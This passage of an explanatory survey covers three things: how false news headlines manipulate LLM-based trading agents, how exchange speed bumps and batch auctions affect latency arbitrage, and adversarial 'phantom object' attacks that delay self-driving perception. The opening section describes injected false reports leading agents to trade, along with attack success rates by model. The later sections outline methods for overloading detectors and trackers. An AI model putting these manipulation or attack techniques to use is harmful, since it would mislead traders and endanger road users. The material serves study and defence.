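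A filter that removed such cues wouldn't help much, because genuine breaking news contains them too. "CEO arrested overnight" reads the same whether it is true or false. Suppose a feed carries 1,000 reports worded like this, of which 10 are false. A filter that uses only the text and blocks half of them will stop about 5 false reports and 495 true ones. The text can still reveal careless fakes. For example, news that named a different company changed only 7% of the agent's decisions. But a well-written fake has no such errors, so a defence needs information from outside the text.

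### What false news did to a portfolio

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on returns across about 100 shares from the Nasdaq-100 index. Its attacker was more powerful because it replaced the news and social media posts about selected shares. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded at recorded prices for one month, without fees. One agent, which decided which tools to use and when, earned 11.59% with genuine news, 7.81% without news and 5.26% with false news.

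A second agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. It earned 5.83% with false news, which Yan and colleagues say was close to its normal result. But in the paper's other tests, the same type of agent earned only 0.91% and 0.99% without an attack, so the comparison doesn't establish that it resisted the false news. It never held more than about 19% of its portfolio in one share, compared with 77% for the first agent. That limits the damage from any single false story, even if the agent treats it as true. One month of trading is too short to say much about the size of these effects.

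### Larger models and groups of agents

A more capable model might notice that a story doesn't fit the other information it has. Wang and Saxena tested this with five of their strongest attacks on five shares, using two larger OpenAI models:

| Model | All five attacks | False facts only | False indicators only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% | 0% |
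| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% | 60% |

They conclude that GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, is no better a defence than GPT-4o. That is true of the overall average, but GPT-5 acted on false facts less than half as often, and false facts were the most effective attack on the main agent. GPT-5 reacted to the false reports only where it already owned the shares, and ignored them for the two shares where it had no position. The samples are small, with 30 runs for false facts and 15 for false indicators. All the models tested are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

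Wang and Saxena say that reasoning also adds seconds to minutes to each decision, which may be longer than the news stays valuable.

They also tested three ways of dividing the work among several agents, on eight shares with 200 attacked runs each. In the *linear* arrangement, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to a trader. In the *star*, three analysts looked at the company's finances, technical indicators and market mood, an aggregator combined their reports, and a trader acted on the result. In the *debate*, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds before the trader decided. A single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs under the same conditions, compared with 28% for the linear arrangement, 9% for the star and 74% for the debate.

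In the debate, the analysts tended to agree on the false story, and the trader treated this as confirmation. The star worked better because the aggregator compared the story with the other analysts' reports and passed on a more cautious summary. The false claim still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, but the trader usually didn't act on it.

It is unclear whether the star can distinguish true news from false. Its analysts all read the same feed, so they had no independent way to confirm an arrest. If the star dismisses a false report of an arrest, it would presumably dismiss a true report with the same wording. Wang and Saxena found almost no false alarms, but they tested only ordinary news, which led to a trade on just one of the eight shares. They didn't test genuine breaking news, where a cautious trader would miss the most profit. The star also needs at least three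 model calls in sequence, even if the analysts work in parallel, and the study didn't measure the added latency.

### Provenance checks and cross-checking

A trading system can get information from outside the text by checking where a report came from or whether other outlets confirm it. Wang and Saxena recommend both checks but did not test either. In an earlier review of 15 academic designs for trading agents, they found none that did both.

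Confirming that a post came from a genuine account doesn't establish that its claim is true. This check wouldn't have stopped the 2013 tweet or the 2026 oil post, because both appeared on the real accounts. A stricter rule would accept only signed statements or official filings from the company concerned. That would block most fakes, but also genuine reports that journalists publish first, which are often the most valuable to a fast trader.

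Waiting for a second outlet would probably have helped in 2013, when the denials came within minutes. It could easily have failed in 2025, when CNBC and Reuters both carried the tariff story, because Reuters had taken it from CNBC, which had taken it from X. PolitiFact reports that CNBC's journalists repeatedly said on air that the White House hadn't confirmed the claim, and that the channel corrected it within about 20 minutes. A program that read only the on-screen headline would have missed the journalists' warnings. A program that cross-checks stories therefore has to count independent sources rather than outlets, which takes longer because it has to trace who copied whom.

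Another option is to let the agent act immediately but limit how much it can trade on one unconfirmed report. A limit of 10% of its buying power would have let Wang and Saxena's agent trade only $2,000 on a false headline instead of about $16,000. The limit adds almost no delay, but it reduces the profit from true news by the same proportion. The agent could trade the rest once another source confirms the report.

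Traders can also learn to discount an unreliable source. *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"* (Davis and Geman, 2026) compared average oil prices in the five minutes before and after Trump's posts about Iran, and found that the changes had been shrinking. Discounting a source requires no check at the moment of decision, but it also means reacting less when the source is right. It offers little protection against a false report from a source with a good record, such as AP in 2013.

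### Many agents reading the same feed

False news could do more harm if many agents act on it together. Human traders often disagree about a report, so some will buy while others sell. Wang and Saxena argue that agents built on the same few models are more likely to react alike, so a single post could trigger many orders in the same direction. If 10,000 agents each traded $16,000 in the same share, they would place $160 million of orders, possibly within seconds. Programs that follow price trends might then add to the price movement without having seen the post.

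The experiments only partly support this. The same headlines worked on models from three companies, but the effect varied widely with the share and with what the agent already planned to do. Agents with different instructions or holdings might not all trade the same way. Wang and Saxena tested each agent alone on recorded prices, so they didn't measure how the agents' orders would affect the market or one another. They also found no published estimate of how many automated readers took part in the 2013 crash. The number of agents now reading the same feeds is equally uncertain, partly because developers tend to keep profitable trading programs private.

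## Deliberate delay on stock exchanges

A trader who stops to check a headline loses profit to those who don't. An exchange can remove this disadvantage by making all its customers wait. Several exchanges have introduced deliberate delays, though mostly to stop the fastest firms from trading at prices a fraction of a second out of date. Most of these delays last at most a few thousandths of a second, whereas MakerDAO's longer auction window and delayed price feed gave people hours to react.

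Researchers have studied two types of delay in live markets, but their data don't show whether the traders' programs followed fixed rules or used learned models. The case for a third design, the batch auction, is mainly theoretical.

### Why a few microseconds matter

Most exchanges trade continuously. They process the messages about each share one at a time, in order of arrival, so even a tiny lead decides who gets a trade.

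Suppose a market maker offers 300 shares at £10.01. The price of a closely related investment jumps, and the shares are now worth £10.03. The market maker's program sends a cancellation, which reaches the exchange 47 microseconds after the jump, but a fast trader's order to buy arrives after 40 microseconds. The exchange processes the purchase first, and the trader gains £6 at the market maker's expense.

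The outdated offer is a *stale quote*, and trading against it for a quick profit is *latency arbitrage*. The practice is legal and works without falsified data, because the market maker's decision, though correct, came seven microseconds late.

Faster equipment doesn't fully protect the market maker. If ten other firms try to buy the same shares and are all as fast as the market maker, its cancellation arrives first only one time in 11 on average. Market makers cover the resulting losses by widening their spreads, so other investors pay for them.

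### Latency races in London

Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost, because a failed order leaves no trace in the order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include failed orders. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest UK-listed companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. A single clock timestamped each message to a tenth of a microsecond.

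In the study, a race occurred when several firms sent messages about the same price within a window too short for the second firm to have reacted to the first firm's message. This window averaged about 200 microseconds. At least one of the firms also had to be trying to trade, and some had to succeed while others failed.

Each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's, because the two messages took different routes through the exchange's computers.

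Races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day for the average FTSE 100 share but accounted for about 22% of the index's trading volume. Three firms won about 55% of races and lost about 66%. A predictive model that takes a couple of hundred microseconds to respond would lose most of these races to a simple rule, unless it had computed its response in advance.

The average race was worth about £2. On a £10,000 trade outside a race, latency arbitrage accounted for about 53 pence of a total trading cost of just over £3. Aquilina and colleagues therefore estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would make trading 17% cheaper, assuming market makers passed on the whole saving.

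They estimate that about £60 million a year is at stake in the UK and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The global figure is much less certain, because they calculated it by applying the relationship between trading volume and race profits from nine weeks in London to every other market. US courts and regulators now use the global figure in arguments for slowing trading down. For example, in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the federal appeals judge Rosenbaum (2026) gives it as the amount investors lose each year, without mentioning the extrapolation.

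### IEX's delay for all incoming orders

The US exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. This kind of delay is called a *speed bump*. IEX also has software that monitors prices on other exchanges and updates certain orders when a price is about to change.

Rosenbaum says that information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. With travel times chosen for illustration, a race on IEX would go like this:

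1. A share's price starts to rise on another exchange.
2. A fast trader's order to buy the stale quote reaches IEX after 200 microseconds and enters the coil.
3. News of the price change reaches IEX's software after 250 microseconds. It doesn't pass through the coil, so the software can update the quote almost immediately.
4. The trader's order leaves the coil after 550 microseconds and finds that the old price is gone.

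The delay alone would achieve very little. If the market maker's own cancellation arrived after 210 microseconds, it would also go through the coil, emerge after 560 and still lose the race by ten microseconds. The protection comes from IEX's software, which has a head start of about 300 microseconds in this example.

Manipulators could also target the software. On IEX's new options exchange, it uses quotes from 11 other exchanges to calculate how unstable prices are, then cancels or reprices the quotes of market makers who have opted in. Someone could try to trigger it by placing and cancelling misleading orders on those exchanges. A flood of messages that delayed the data from those exchanges by more than the head start would defeat the protection.

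### TSX Alpha's delay for some orders

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced an *asymmetric* speed bump on September 21, 2015. It held back almost all incoming messages for a random time between one and three milliseconds. Market makers could pay a higher fee to place and cancel orders without delay if each order was large enough (at least 500 shares) and couldn't trade immediately on arrival.

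This gives a market maker time to cancel a stale quote before a fast trader's order gets through. It also lets the market maker avoid ordinary investors who want to trade a large quantity. Suppose an investor wants 3,000 shares and three exchanges, including Alpha, each display 1,000 at the best price:

1. The investor's broker sends an order to all three exchanges at once.
2. The orders on the other two exchanges trade within microseconds, while the third is still waiting at Alpha.
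3. A market maker on Alpha sees those trades, suspects that a large buyer is at work, and cancels its offer without delay.
4. The third order finds nothing at the original price, so the investor has to pay more for the last 1,000 shares.

If the delay were always two milliseconds, the broker could send the order to Alpha two milliseconds before sending orders to the other exchanges. Because the delay is random, the broker can't time this reliably. A small investor who wants 300 shares doesn't have this problem, since the whole order can go to Alpha.

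### Batch auctions

In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clears them together at one price. This removes both continuous trading and the processing of orders one at a time. Budish, Cramton and Shim trace latency arbitrage to the combination of these two features in a 2015 model that Aquilina and colleagues build on.

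In the earlier example, the order to buy arrived after 40 microseconds and the cancellation after 47. With an interval of 100,000 microseconds, both would almost certainly arrive before the same auction. The exchange would apply the cancellation before clearing, and the fast trader would find no offer at £10.01. Speed would matter only if the interval ended in the seven microseconds between the two messages, a chance of 0.007%.

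Even then, competition between buyers would limit the loss. Suppose the offer of 300 shares at £10.01 is still there, and two traders each want 300 shares, one at up to £10.03 and the other at up to £10.02. At £10.02 they want 600 shares in total, but only 300 are available. At £10.03 only the first trader still wants to buy, so the auction clears there and the market maker loses nothing. In continuous trading the faster buyer would have paid £10.01, and a fast trader with no competitors could still get that price in the auction.

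The drawback is that everyone waits 50 milliseconds on average, during which prices on other exchanges may move. This delay doesn't matter to a pension fund, but it adds risk for a program that hedges its trades on several exchanges at once.

Exchanges haven't rushed to adopt batch auctions, even though these may save investors money. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) argues that established exchanges share in the profits from the speed race, so they have little reason to end it. They can charge for fast data feeds and for space next to their computers, both of which would be worth much less if microseconds stopped mattering.

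### Studies that found better trading conditions

IEX became a full stock exchange in 2016 and moved shares to exchange trading in alphabetical order of their ticker symbols. This created a natural experiment, like the one with Nasdaq's data channels. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) compared changes in shares that had moved with changes in shares that hadn't.

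Trading costs fell on average, and fell most for shares that investors had already traded heavily on IEX. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders. Prices became more accurate on average, but for the shares with the most IEX trading, past returns predicted future returns better than before, which suggests that prices were adjusting more slowly.

Hu measured the effect of the delay together with the effect of IEX becoming an exchange, which gave its displayed prices legal protection. Other venues could no longer ignore those prices when they were the best available, and this could have lowered trading costs by itself.

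Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain also found improvements in *Effects of a Speed Bump on Market Quality and Exchange Competition* (2018). After the speed bump, traders reacted more slowly to changes in the order book, detected fewer of other investors' orders and did less backrunning (trading just behind someone else's order). Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the better trading conditions to a drop in quotes that appeared and vanished almost at once. Exchanges with no plans for a speed bump lost market share and their share prices suffered, which was bad for their owners but isn't evidence of harm to investors.

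### Disputed evidence from TSX Alpha

Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, studied 232 large Canadian shares for six months before and after Alpha introduced its asymmetric delay:

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread across all exchanges | 3.47 cents | 3.76 cents |
| Market makers' losses to better-informed traders, per share, on Alpha | 2.94 cents | 2.13 cents |
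| The same losses on other exchanges | 3.48 cents | 3.74 cents |
| Share of Alpha's displayed quantity that large orders could obtain | 85% | 34% |
| Time for which Alpha matched the best price | 60% | 36% |

Chen and colleagues attribute 0.24 cents of the increase in the spread to the redesign, after adjusting for share price, trading volume and volatility over the ten weeks on either side of the change. The quantity displayed at the best price rose by 17%, but much of the quantity displayed on Alpha disappeared when someone tried to trade with it.

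Market makers on Alpha benefited while those on other exchanges lost more. Alpha's market makers didn't pass on the benefit by offering better prices than everyone else. A market maker that is alone at the best price receives the first order itself, so it gets no warning from trades elsewhere.

On the same day, Alpha also started paying a rebate to traders who accepted an existing offer, which attracts small investors' orders, and brokers no longer had to send orders there when it had the best price. Chen and colleagues therefore compared it with CX-2, an exchange with almost the same fees and no speed bump. The two differed only when Alpha had orders that could escape the delay. The arrival of three earlier exchanges with similar fees mainly affected shares with a large quantity on offer at each price, while Alpha's did most damage in shares whose price moves easily.

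*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), a Bank of Canada study of the same redesign, found no evidence that it affected trading costs across the market. The study also found little sign that Alpha drew small investors' orders away from exchanges with ordinary fees.

The disappearing quotes are the most convincing part of the case against Alpha, because the change was very large and appeared exactly when market makers could use the exemption. The rise in costs is more doubtful, because it was a quarter of a cent, about 7% of the original spread, and other events in autumn 2015 could have caused or hidden a change of that size.

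### Halts after large price moves

Speed bumps operate all day, but a trading halt starts only after a large price move. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day, and rises in the index don't trigger any of these rules.

Individual shares also have price limits, under a system called *Limit Up-Limit Down* that regulators introduced after the 2010 flash crash. For most large companies, shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $20, trades must take place between $19 and $21. Trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds. These limits would have prevented the trades at a penny in 2010.

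The prospect of a trading halt can encourage the selling that the halt is meant to calm. Traders who expect a halt may sell early in case they can't sell later, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day when it moved 7%. On January 4, the first trading day under the rules, the index fell 5%, then reached 7% within minutes of reopening. On January 7, it hit both limits again after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. The authorities suspended the rules that day and blamed a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices toward the limit.

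US share prices triggered the 7% halt on four days in March 2020 but never reached the 13% threshold. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so traders had much more reason to expect a second halt and very little time to sell before it. The comparison supports the magnet effect but doesn't prove it, because Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the rules.

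### Which attacks a delay can stop

| Design | Trading against stale quotes | Flooding | Misleading orders | False headlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal delay with automatic repricing | Protects repriced orders | No protection | Little effect | No protection |
| Delay with exemptions | Protects exempt market makers | No protection | May make them safer to place | No protection |
| Batch auction | Removes almost all the advantage of speed | Can reduce published messages, but not incoming ones | Can hide very brief orders | No protection |
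| Trading halt | Works only after a large move | Gives systems time to catch up | No direct protection | Helps only if prices move far enough |

A speed bump can't clear an overloaded queue. It holds each message for the same 350 microseconds, so a burst reaches the exchange's matching computer as tightly packed as before. Aquilina and colleagues point out that if a million messages about one share arrived together, the exchange would still have to process them one at a time. Message limits deal with this problem more directly.

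A batch auction could reduce traffic on the data feeds if the exchange published orders only after each auction. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, an order that lasts five milliseconds has a 95% chance of being placed and cancelled within one interval, in which case nobody outside the exchange would see it. The exchange would still have to handle every order and cancellation. Delayed publication would also hide brief spoofing orders from the traders they are meant to mislead, but a spoofer could leave the orders in place for a few auctions.

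Alpha's design may even help spoofers, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this. Anyone who tries to accept a false order there has to wait at least a millisecond, while the spoofer can cancel immediately if the order qualifies for the exemption.

None of the speed bumps would give a trader time to check the news. Prices fell for about two minutes after the false Associated Press tweet in 2013, more than 300,000 times as long as IEX's delay. A market-wide halt lasts long enough for someone to issue a denial, but it starts only if the S&P 500 falls by at least 7%, and the index lost less than 1% on the day of the tweet. The false tariff report of April 2025 pushed the index up by more than 7%, but the halt doesn't apply to rises.

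### The rules in 2026

Other exchanges have copied parts of IEX's approach. NYSE American, a smaller sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange, introduced a 350-microsecond delay in July 2017, according to Markets Media's *NYSE American Debuts Speed Bump* (2017). It dropped the delay in 2019. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) reports that a large US futures exchange introduced a delay for two precious-metals contracts in May 2019, and that Germany's Eurex began a trial in options a month later.

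US regulators have been less willing to accept asymmetric delays for shares. The SEC did not approve the Chicago Stock Exchange's plan to delay only orders that trade against existing quotes. The consultancy Greenwich believes the main obstacle was legal protection for the exchange's quotes. Brokers would have had to seek out those quotes while market makers had extra time to withdraw them.

IEX has had more success, winning SEC approval for its options exchange in September 2025. Citadel Securities, a trading firm that accounts for about 30% of US options trading, challenged the decision in court, but Rosenbaum and two other judges rejected the challenge on May 29, 2026. Options market makers are especially exposed to stale quotes because one change in a share's price can require them to update their quotes on hundreds or thousands of options.

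The judges ruled only on whether the SEC had acted reasonably on enough evidence, not on whether the design works. Much of that evidence came from market makers who stood to benefit, including one that spends at least $10 million a year on reducing such losses. IEX calculated that its software would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, though the figure was as high as 0.2% for some options. Citadel argued that many ordinary investors might trade in those moments, but gave no evidence.

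IEX's new options exchange opened on October 2, 2026, according to OCC (2026), the company that settles US options trades. IEX's share exchange handled more than 4% of US share trading in the third quarter. No one knows yet whether the options exchange will lower investors' costs.

IEX will stop cancelling outstanding orders during trading halts, ahead of new rules for the consolidated data feed, according to the SEC's August notice *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026). Trading then won't have to restart from an empty book, but traders will have to update their orders before it resumes or risk trading at old prices.

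A larger change could come from the SEC's recent proposal, listed in PolicyRisk's *IEX Updates Rules for Discretionary Trading Orders*, to scrap the rule that stops venues from ignoring better prices elsewhere. Without that rule, US brokers could more easily avoid an exchange whose delay they disliked, as Canadian brokers already can with Alpha. An exchange with a speed bump would then have to convince brokers that its prices justify the delay.

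## Phantom objects in driving perception

A self-driving car can't pause the traffic around it the way an exchange can make all its customers wait. Some steps in the car's camera software take longer when an image seems to contain more objects. Researchers have altered images so that the software detects hundreds or thousands of objects that aren't there and produces its results too late.

Researchers have carried out this attack only in experiments, with recorded video, driving simulators and projectors. By fooling the learned network that recognises objects, the attack aims to overload the later steps, which follow fixed rules and do most of the extra work.

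### From an image to tracked objects

In most of these experiments, the software processes each video frame in three steps:

1. A neural network, the *detector*, proposes boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, commonly 0.25.
2. A filter removes duplicates, because several boxes often surround the same car. The usual method, *non-maximum suppression*, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the best remaining box.
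3. A *tracker* predicts where each known object should be by now and matches these predictions with the new boxes. A box without a match can start a new track. The tracker keeps a track without a match for a while, often 30 frames, because a pedestrian may only have stepped behind a van.

The detector does the same amount of calculation for every image of a given size, but the other two steps do more when there are more boxes.

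The filter measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two squares 100 pixels wide, one shifted sideways by 50 pixels, share 5,000 of 15,000 pixels, or 33%, so a filter with a limit of 45% keeps both. If n boxes reach the filter and none overlap enough to be duplicates, it compares every box with every other. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 40 million for 9,000.

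The tracker's workload grows roughly with the number of tracks multiplied by the number of boxes. With 20 of each, it checks 400 pairs. Suppose the software allows at most 500 boxes per frame, and an attacker makes 500 new boxes appear in each frame. After 30 frames, the tracker could hold 15,000 tracks and would have to check 7.5 million pairs per frame, even though no frame exceeded the limit.

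### How an altered image adds boxes

A detector considers thousands of possible boxes in every image, and nearly all of them score too low to count. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) showed that small changes to the pixels can push many of these scores over the threshold without adding anything that a person would see as a car.

An optimisation program searched for one pattern of changes that would push as many boxes as possible past the threshold on any frame of a driving video. The search also favoured patterns that kept these boxes small, so that the filter couldn't remove them as duplicates, and left the boxes around real objects in place. Real objects in driving images tend to be near the middle, so the phantoms appeared mainly at the sides. On a collection of general photographs, where objects can be anywhere, the same approach added only about a third as many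 boxes.

On driving images, the number of boxes reaching the filter rose from 80 to 9,000, and the detector still found 77% of the objects it had found before. Filtering took 13 milliseconds instead of 2.2. Filtering time grew far less than the number of comparisons because a graphics processor does many of them at once. The total time per image rose by 45%.

A second version of the pattern was not designed to preserve real objects. It sent 19,200 boxes to the filter and raised filtering time to 37.1 milliseconds. Shapira and colleagues used this version to slow a video system from about 40 frames a second to 16. But the detector found only 18% of the original objects, so an attacker who wants the largest delay gives up most of the concealment.

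### From the filter to the tracker

*Overload* (2023) also attacked the filter, but criticised the earlier attacks for needing too much computation to prepare. It measured filtering times on a Jetson NX, a small computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles. Many detectors limit how many boxes they pass on, which also limits how much a flood of boxes can slow the tracker.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) got around the limit by exploiting the tracker's memory. Its altered frames first make the tracker start many new tracks. Later frames make old phantoms reappear before the tracker would delete them, so the tracks accumulate.

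They tested four trackers on two video collections and three graphics processors. Tracking time increased by an average of 453.8 times its normal value, and total pipeline time by 28.4 times. Much of the tracking average comes from one tracker, FairMOT, whose tracking time increased by 1,573 to 2,648 times on one of the collections. The median increase in tracking time across the 24 combinations was about 236 times.

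The table compares the two attacks. The times are for one video collection on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card that Ma and colleagues say real self-driving cars have used.

| Tracker | Time per frame, *Overload* | Time per frame, *SlowTrack* | Simulated crashes, *Overload* | Simulated crashes, *SlowTrack* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SORT | 411 ms | 1,082 ms | 7 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| FairMOT | 914 ms | 1,731 ms | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
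| ByteTrack | 427 ms | 621 ms | 8 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| BoT-SORT | 3,195 ms | 4,101 ms | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

SlowTrack caused a crash in 95% of simulated runs across two scenarios, one with another car changing lanes and one at a junction with stop signs. Without an attack, the car never crashed in either. Ma and colleagues modelled the delay from their measurements and injected it into Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, rather than feeding altered images to the simulated car. The tests show that late perception can cause crashes in Apollo, but they don't directly show an altered image causing one.

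Longer delays also didn't consistently cause more crashes. *Overload* delayed BoT-SORT by more than three seconds and caused crashes in half the runs, while SlowTrack delayed ByteTrack by about 0.6 seconds and caused them in 85%. The length of the delay alone doesn't easily explain this difference, so the 95% is better read as a sign of serious danger than as a precise rate.

### Detectors without a filter

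Some newer detectors learn to propose one box per object, so they don't need non-maximum suppression, the step that *Phantom Sponges* and *Overload* attacked. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) found that removing this step leaves the tracker as the weak point. Their attack floods the tracker with phantom boxes, spread across the image so that the boxes start separate tracks.

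They tested three such detectors, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR. The first two produce 8,400 candidate boxes per image, and RT-DETR produces 300. For each detector, the researchers computed one fixed pattern from some frames of recorded driving video and added it unchanged to 593 other frames. They measured all timings on a Jetson AGX Orin, another small computer for vehicles and robots. The deadline was 33 milliseconds per frame, which corresponds to 30 frames a second.

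The usual limit in this kind of research allows each colour value in a pixel to change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can't normally see. Gu and colleagues also tried changes of up to 32 steps as a stress test:

| Detector and tracker | Slowdown, 8 steps | Missed deadlines, 8 steps | Slowdown, 32 steps | Missed deadlines, 32 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
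| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |
| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLO26, OC-SORT | 1.37× | 0% | 5.09× | 72% |
| RT-DETR, OC-SORT | 1.11× | 0% | 2.19× | 78% |

The slowdowns cover the detector and tracker together. The detector's time stayed within 1% of normal in every case, so the tracker caused the delay. With YOLOv10, the standard attack roughly doubled ByteTrack's running time. ByteTrack normally takes about half of each frame's processing time, so the whole pipeline takes about one and a half times as long, consistent with the deadline condition for a single slowed stage.

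With ByteTrack, an attack of standard size never caused a missed deadline, and only changes four times as large caused sustained misses. Other trackers had less margin. With YOLO26 and OC-SORT, changes of 16 steps caused 69% of deadlines to be missed.

At the standard size, no deadlines were missed, largely because there was time to spare. Even under attack, YOLOv10 and ByteTrack finished 99% of frames within 10 milliseconds, less than a third of the time allowed. RT-DETR combined with BoT-SORT, which also corrects for camera movement, had no spare time even before the attack, and it missed 70% of deadlines under an attack that slowed it by only 1%.

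The size of the effect depended on the scene and the pattern. In a separate run on a crowded video, the standard attack slowed YOLOv10 and ByteTrack by a factor of 1.52, compared with 1.47 in the table. For RT-DETR, one pattern raised the average number of boxes per frame from 22.8 to 36.8, while another under the same size limit raised it to 65.4.

Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detector and can change the image on its way from the camera, for example through a compromised camera driver. Someone with that much access could also blank the image or hold it back, although the car could detect either more easily. Many of the phantoms were objects with little relevance to driving, such as chairs, umbrellas and a dining table. Dropping these categories before tracking would remove some of the phantoms, but an attacker could create phantom cars and pedestrians instead.

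The experiment ran the detector and tracker one after the other. If a car runs them in parallel, with the tracker working on one frame while the detector starts the next, a slower tracker won't reduce the frame rate until it takes longer than the detector. Beyond that point, the overall slowdown in processing can approach that of the tracker itself.

### Crafted images and random noise

Both *Phantom Sponges* and *TrackFlood* compared crafted changes with random ones of the same permitted size. Shapira and colleagues added randomly coloured pixels to their images at several strengths. These patterns didn't slow the detector and even shortened the filtering time.

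Gu and colleagues made a smaller check with YOLOv10 on six frames, counting boxes but not measuring time:

| Change to the image, up to 8 steps | Average number of boxes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.5 |
| Random noise, first kind | 7.3 |
| Random noise, second kind | 7.7 |
| Crafted pattern | 10.5 |

Six frames and one sample of each kind of noise are weak evidence on their own, but the result agrees with the earlier one. A likely reason is that random changes raise some confidence scores and lower others, while a crafted pattern raises thousands together.

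In the experiment on misleading orders, random orders were enough to eliminate one trading model's small advantage over guessing. Random noise may also make a driving system's answers worse, but neither comparison suggests that it delays them. A developer who tests a camera system only with rain, blur and sensor noise could therefore see it meet every deadline and still miss this weakness.

### Disagreement about the size of the delays

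*Latency NMS Attacks*, a 2025 re-evaluation, concludes that attacks on the filter are "just fantasy" in their current form. It tested them under conditions meant to resemble real use, with different hardware, model formats and compressed models. The attacks didn't produce the delays their inventors had reported and didn't transfer to other models. The added delay stayed within what the later steps could tolerate, and all three defences tested worked.

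Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, had found almost the opposite. In their tests, *Phantom Sponges* and *Overload* pushed processing past 33 milliseconds per frame even on an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor. They explain that on fast processors, most of the filtering time is spent moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor, so extra computing power doesn't remove the problem. Their A100 also shared its memory bandwidth with other users, which a car's computer might not have to do.

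Part of the disagreement is about the deadline. In the *Phantom Sponges* video test, an attacked frame took 62.2 milliseconds to process. That is nearly twice the time available at 30 frames a second, but within the 100 milliseconds that some researchers accept for a self-driving car's whole response. The longer limit would leave about 38 milliseconds for tracking, planning and control.

Shapira and colleagues' own data support the finding about transfer. A pattern that sent 19,200 boxes to the filter in YOLOv5 sent only 10 in YOLOv3 and 5 in YOLOv4. They then trained one pattern on all three models, and it sent more than 11,000 boxes to the filter in each. They conclude that an attacker needn't know which model the victim uses. But they tested this pattern only on the models it had been trained on, so the attacker must at least include the victim's model in the training.

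None of this rules out attacks on the tracker, because the re-evaluation concerned the filter. SlowTrack's delays of 0.6 to 4 seconds would exceed any of these deadlines.

### From altered files to projected light

Most of these attacks change the image file directly, including the sky and other areas that nobody could alter on a real street. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether SlowTrack would work in the physical world. An earlier group had tried printed patches. Muller, Song and colleagues report in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* that those patches had to be large and within 1.8 metres of the camera, took 22 to 39 minutes to compute for each scene, and caused a latency of at most 0.03 seconds.

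Two groups have since projected patterns of light onto roads, buildings and vehicles. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average latency of 2.5 seconds across several perception systems, scenes and types of hardware. In the same physical setting, *SlowTrack* caused about a ninth as much delay and *Phantom Sponges* about a tenth. In driving simulators, its attack led to collisions or missed stop signs in 97% of cases on average, while the older attacks never did.

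Muller and colleagues developed DetStorm, a system that adapts the projected pattern as the scene changes. It increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and delayed perception by up to 8.1 seconds. In simulations with Autoware, an open-source driving system, delays of 0.27 seconds or more led to collisions.

These results narrow the gap between digital and physical attacks but don't close it. The attacker still needs a projector near the victim, perhaps on another vehicle or a drone, and the projection must be bright enough to show up against other light. Both attacks were designed mainly for an attacker who knows the victim's detector, although Muller and colleagues also tried attacks without that knowledge. The 8.1-second figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to a typical attempt.

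### Training the detector to ignore phantoms

Training a detector on altered images can stop phantom boxes by teaching it to ignore the alterations. Wang and colleagues focused this training on the background because attacks create phantoms there more easily than on real objects. On a Jetson Orin NX, their method raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. The method adds no step while the car is driving.

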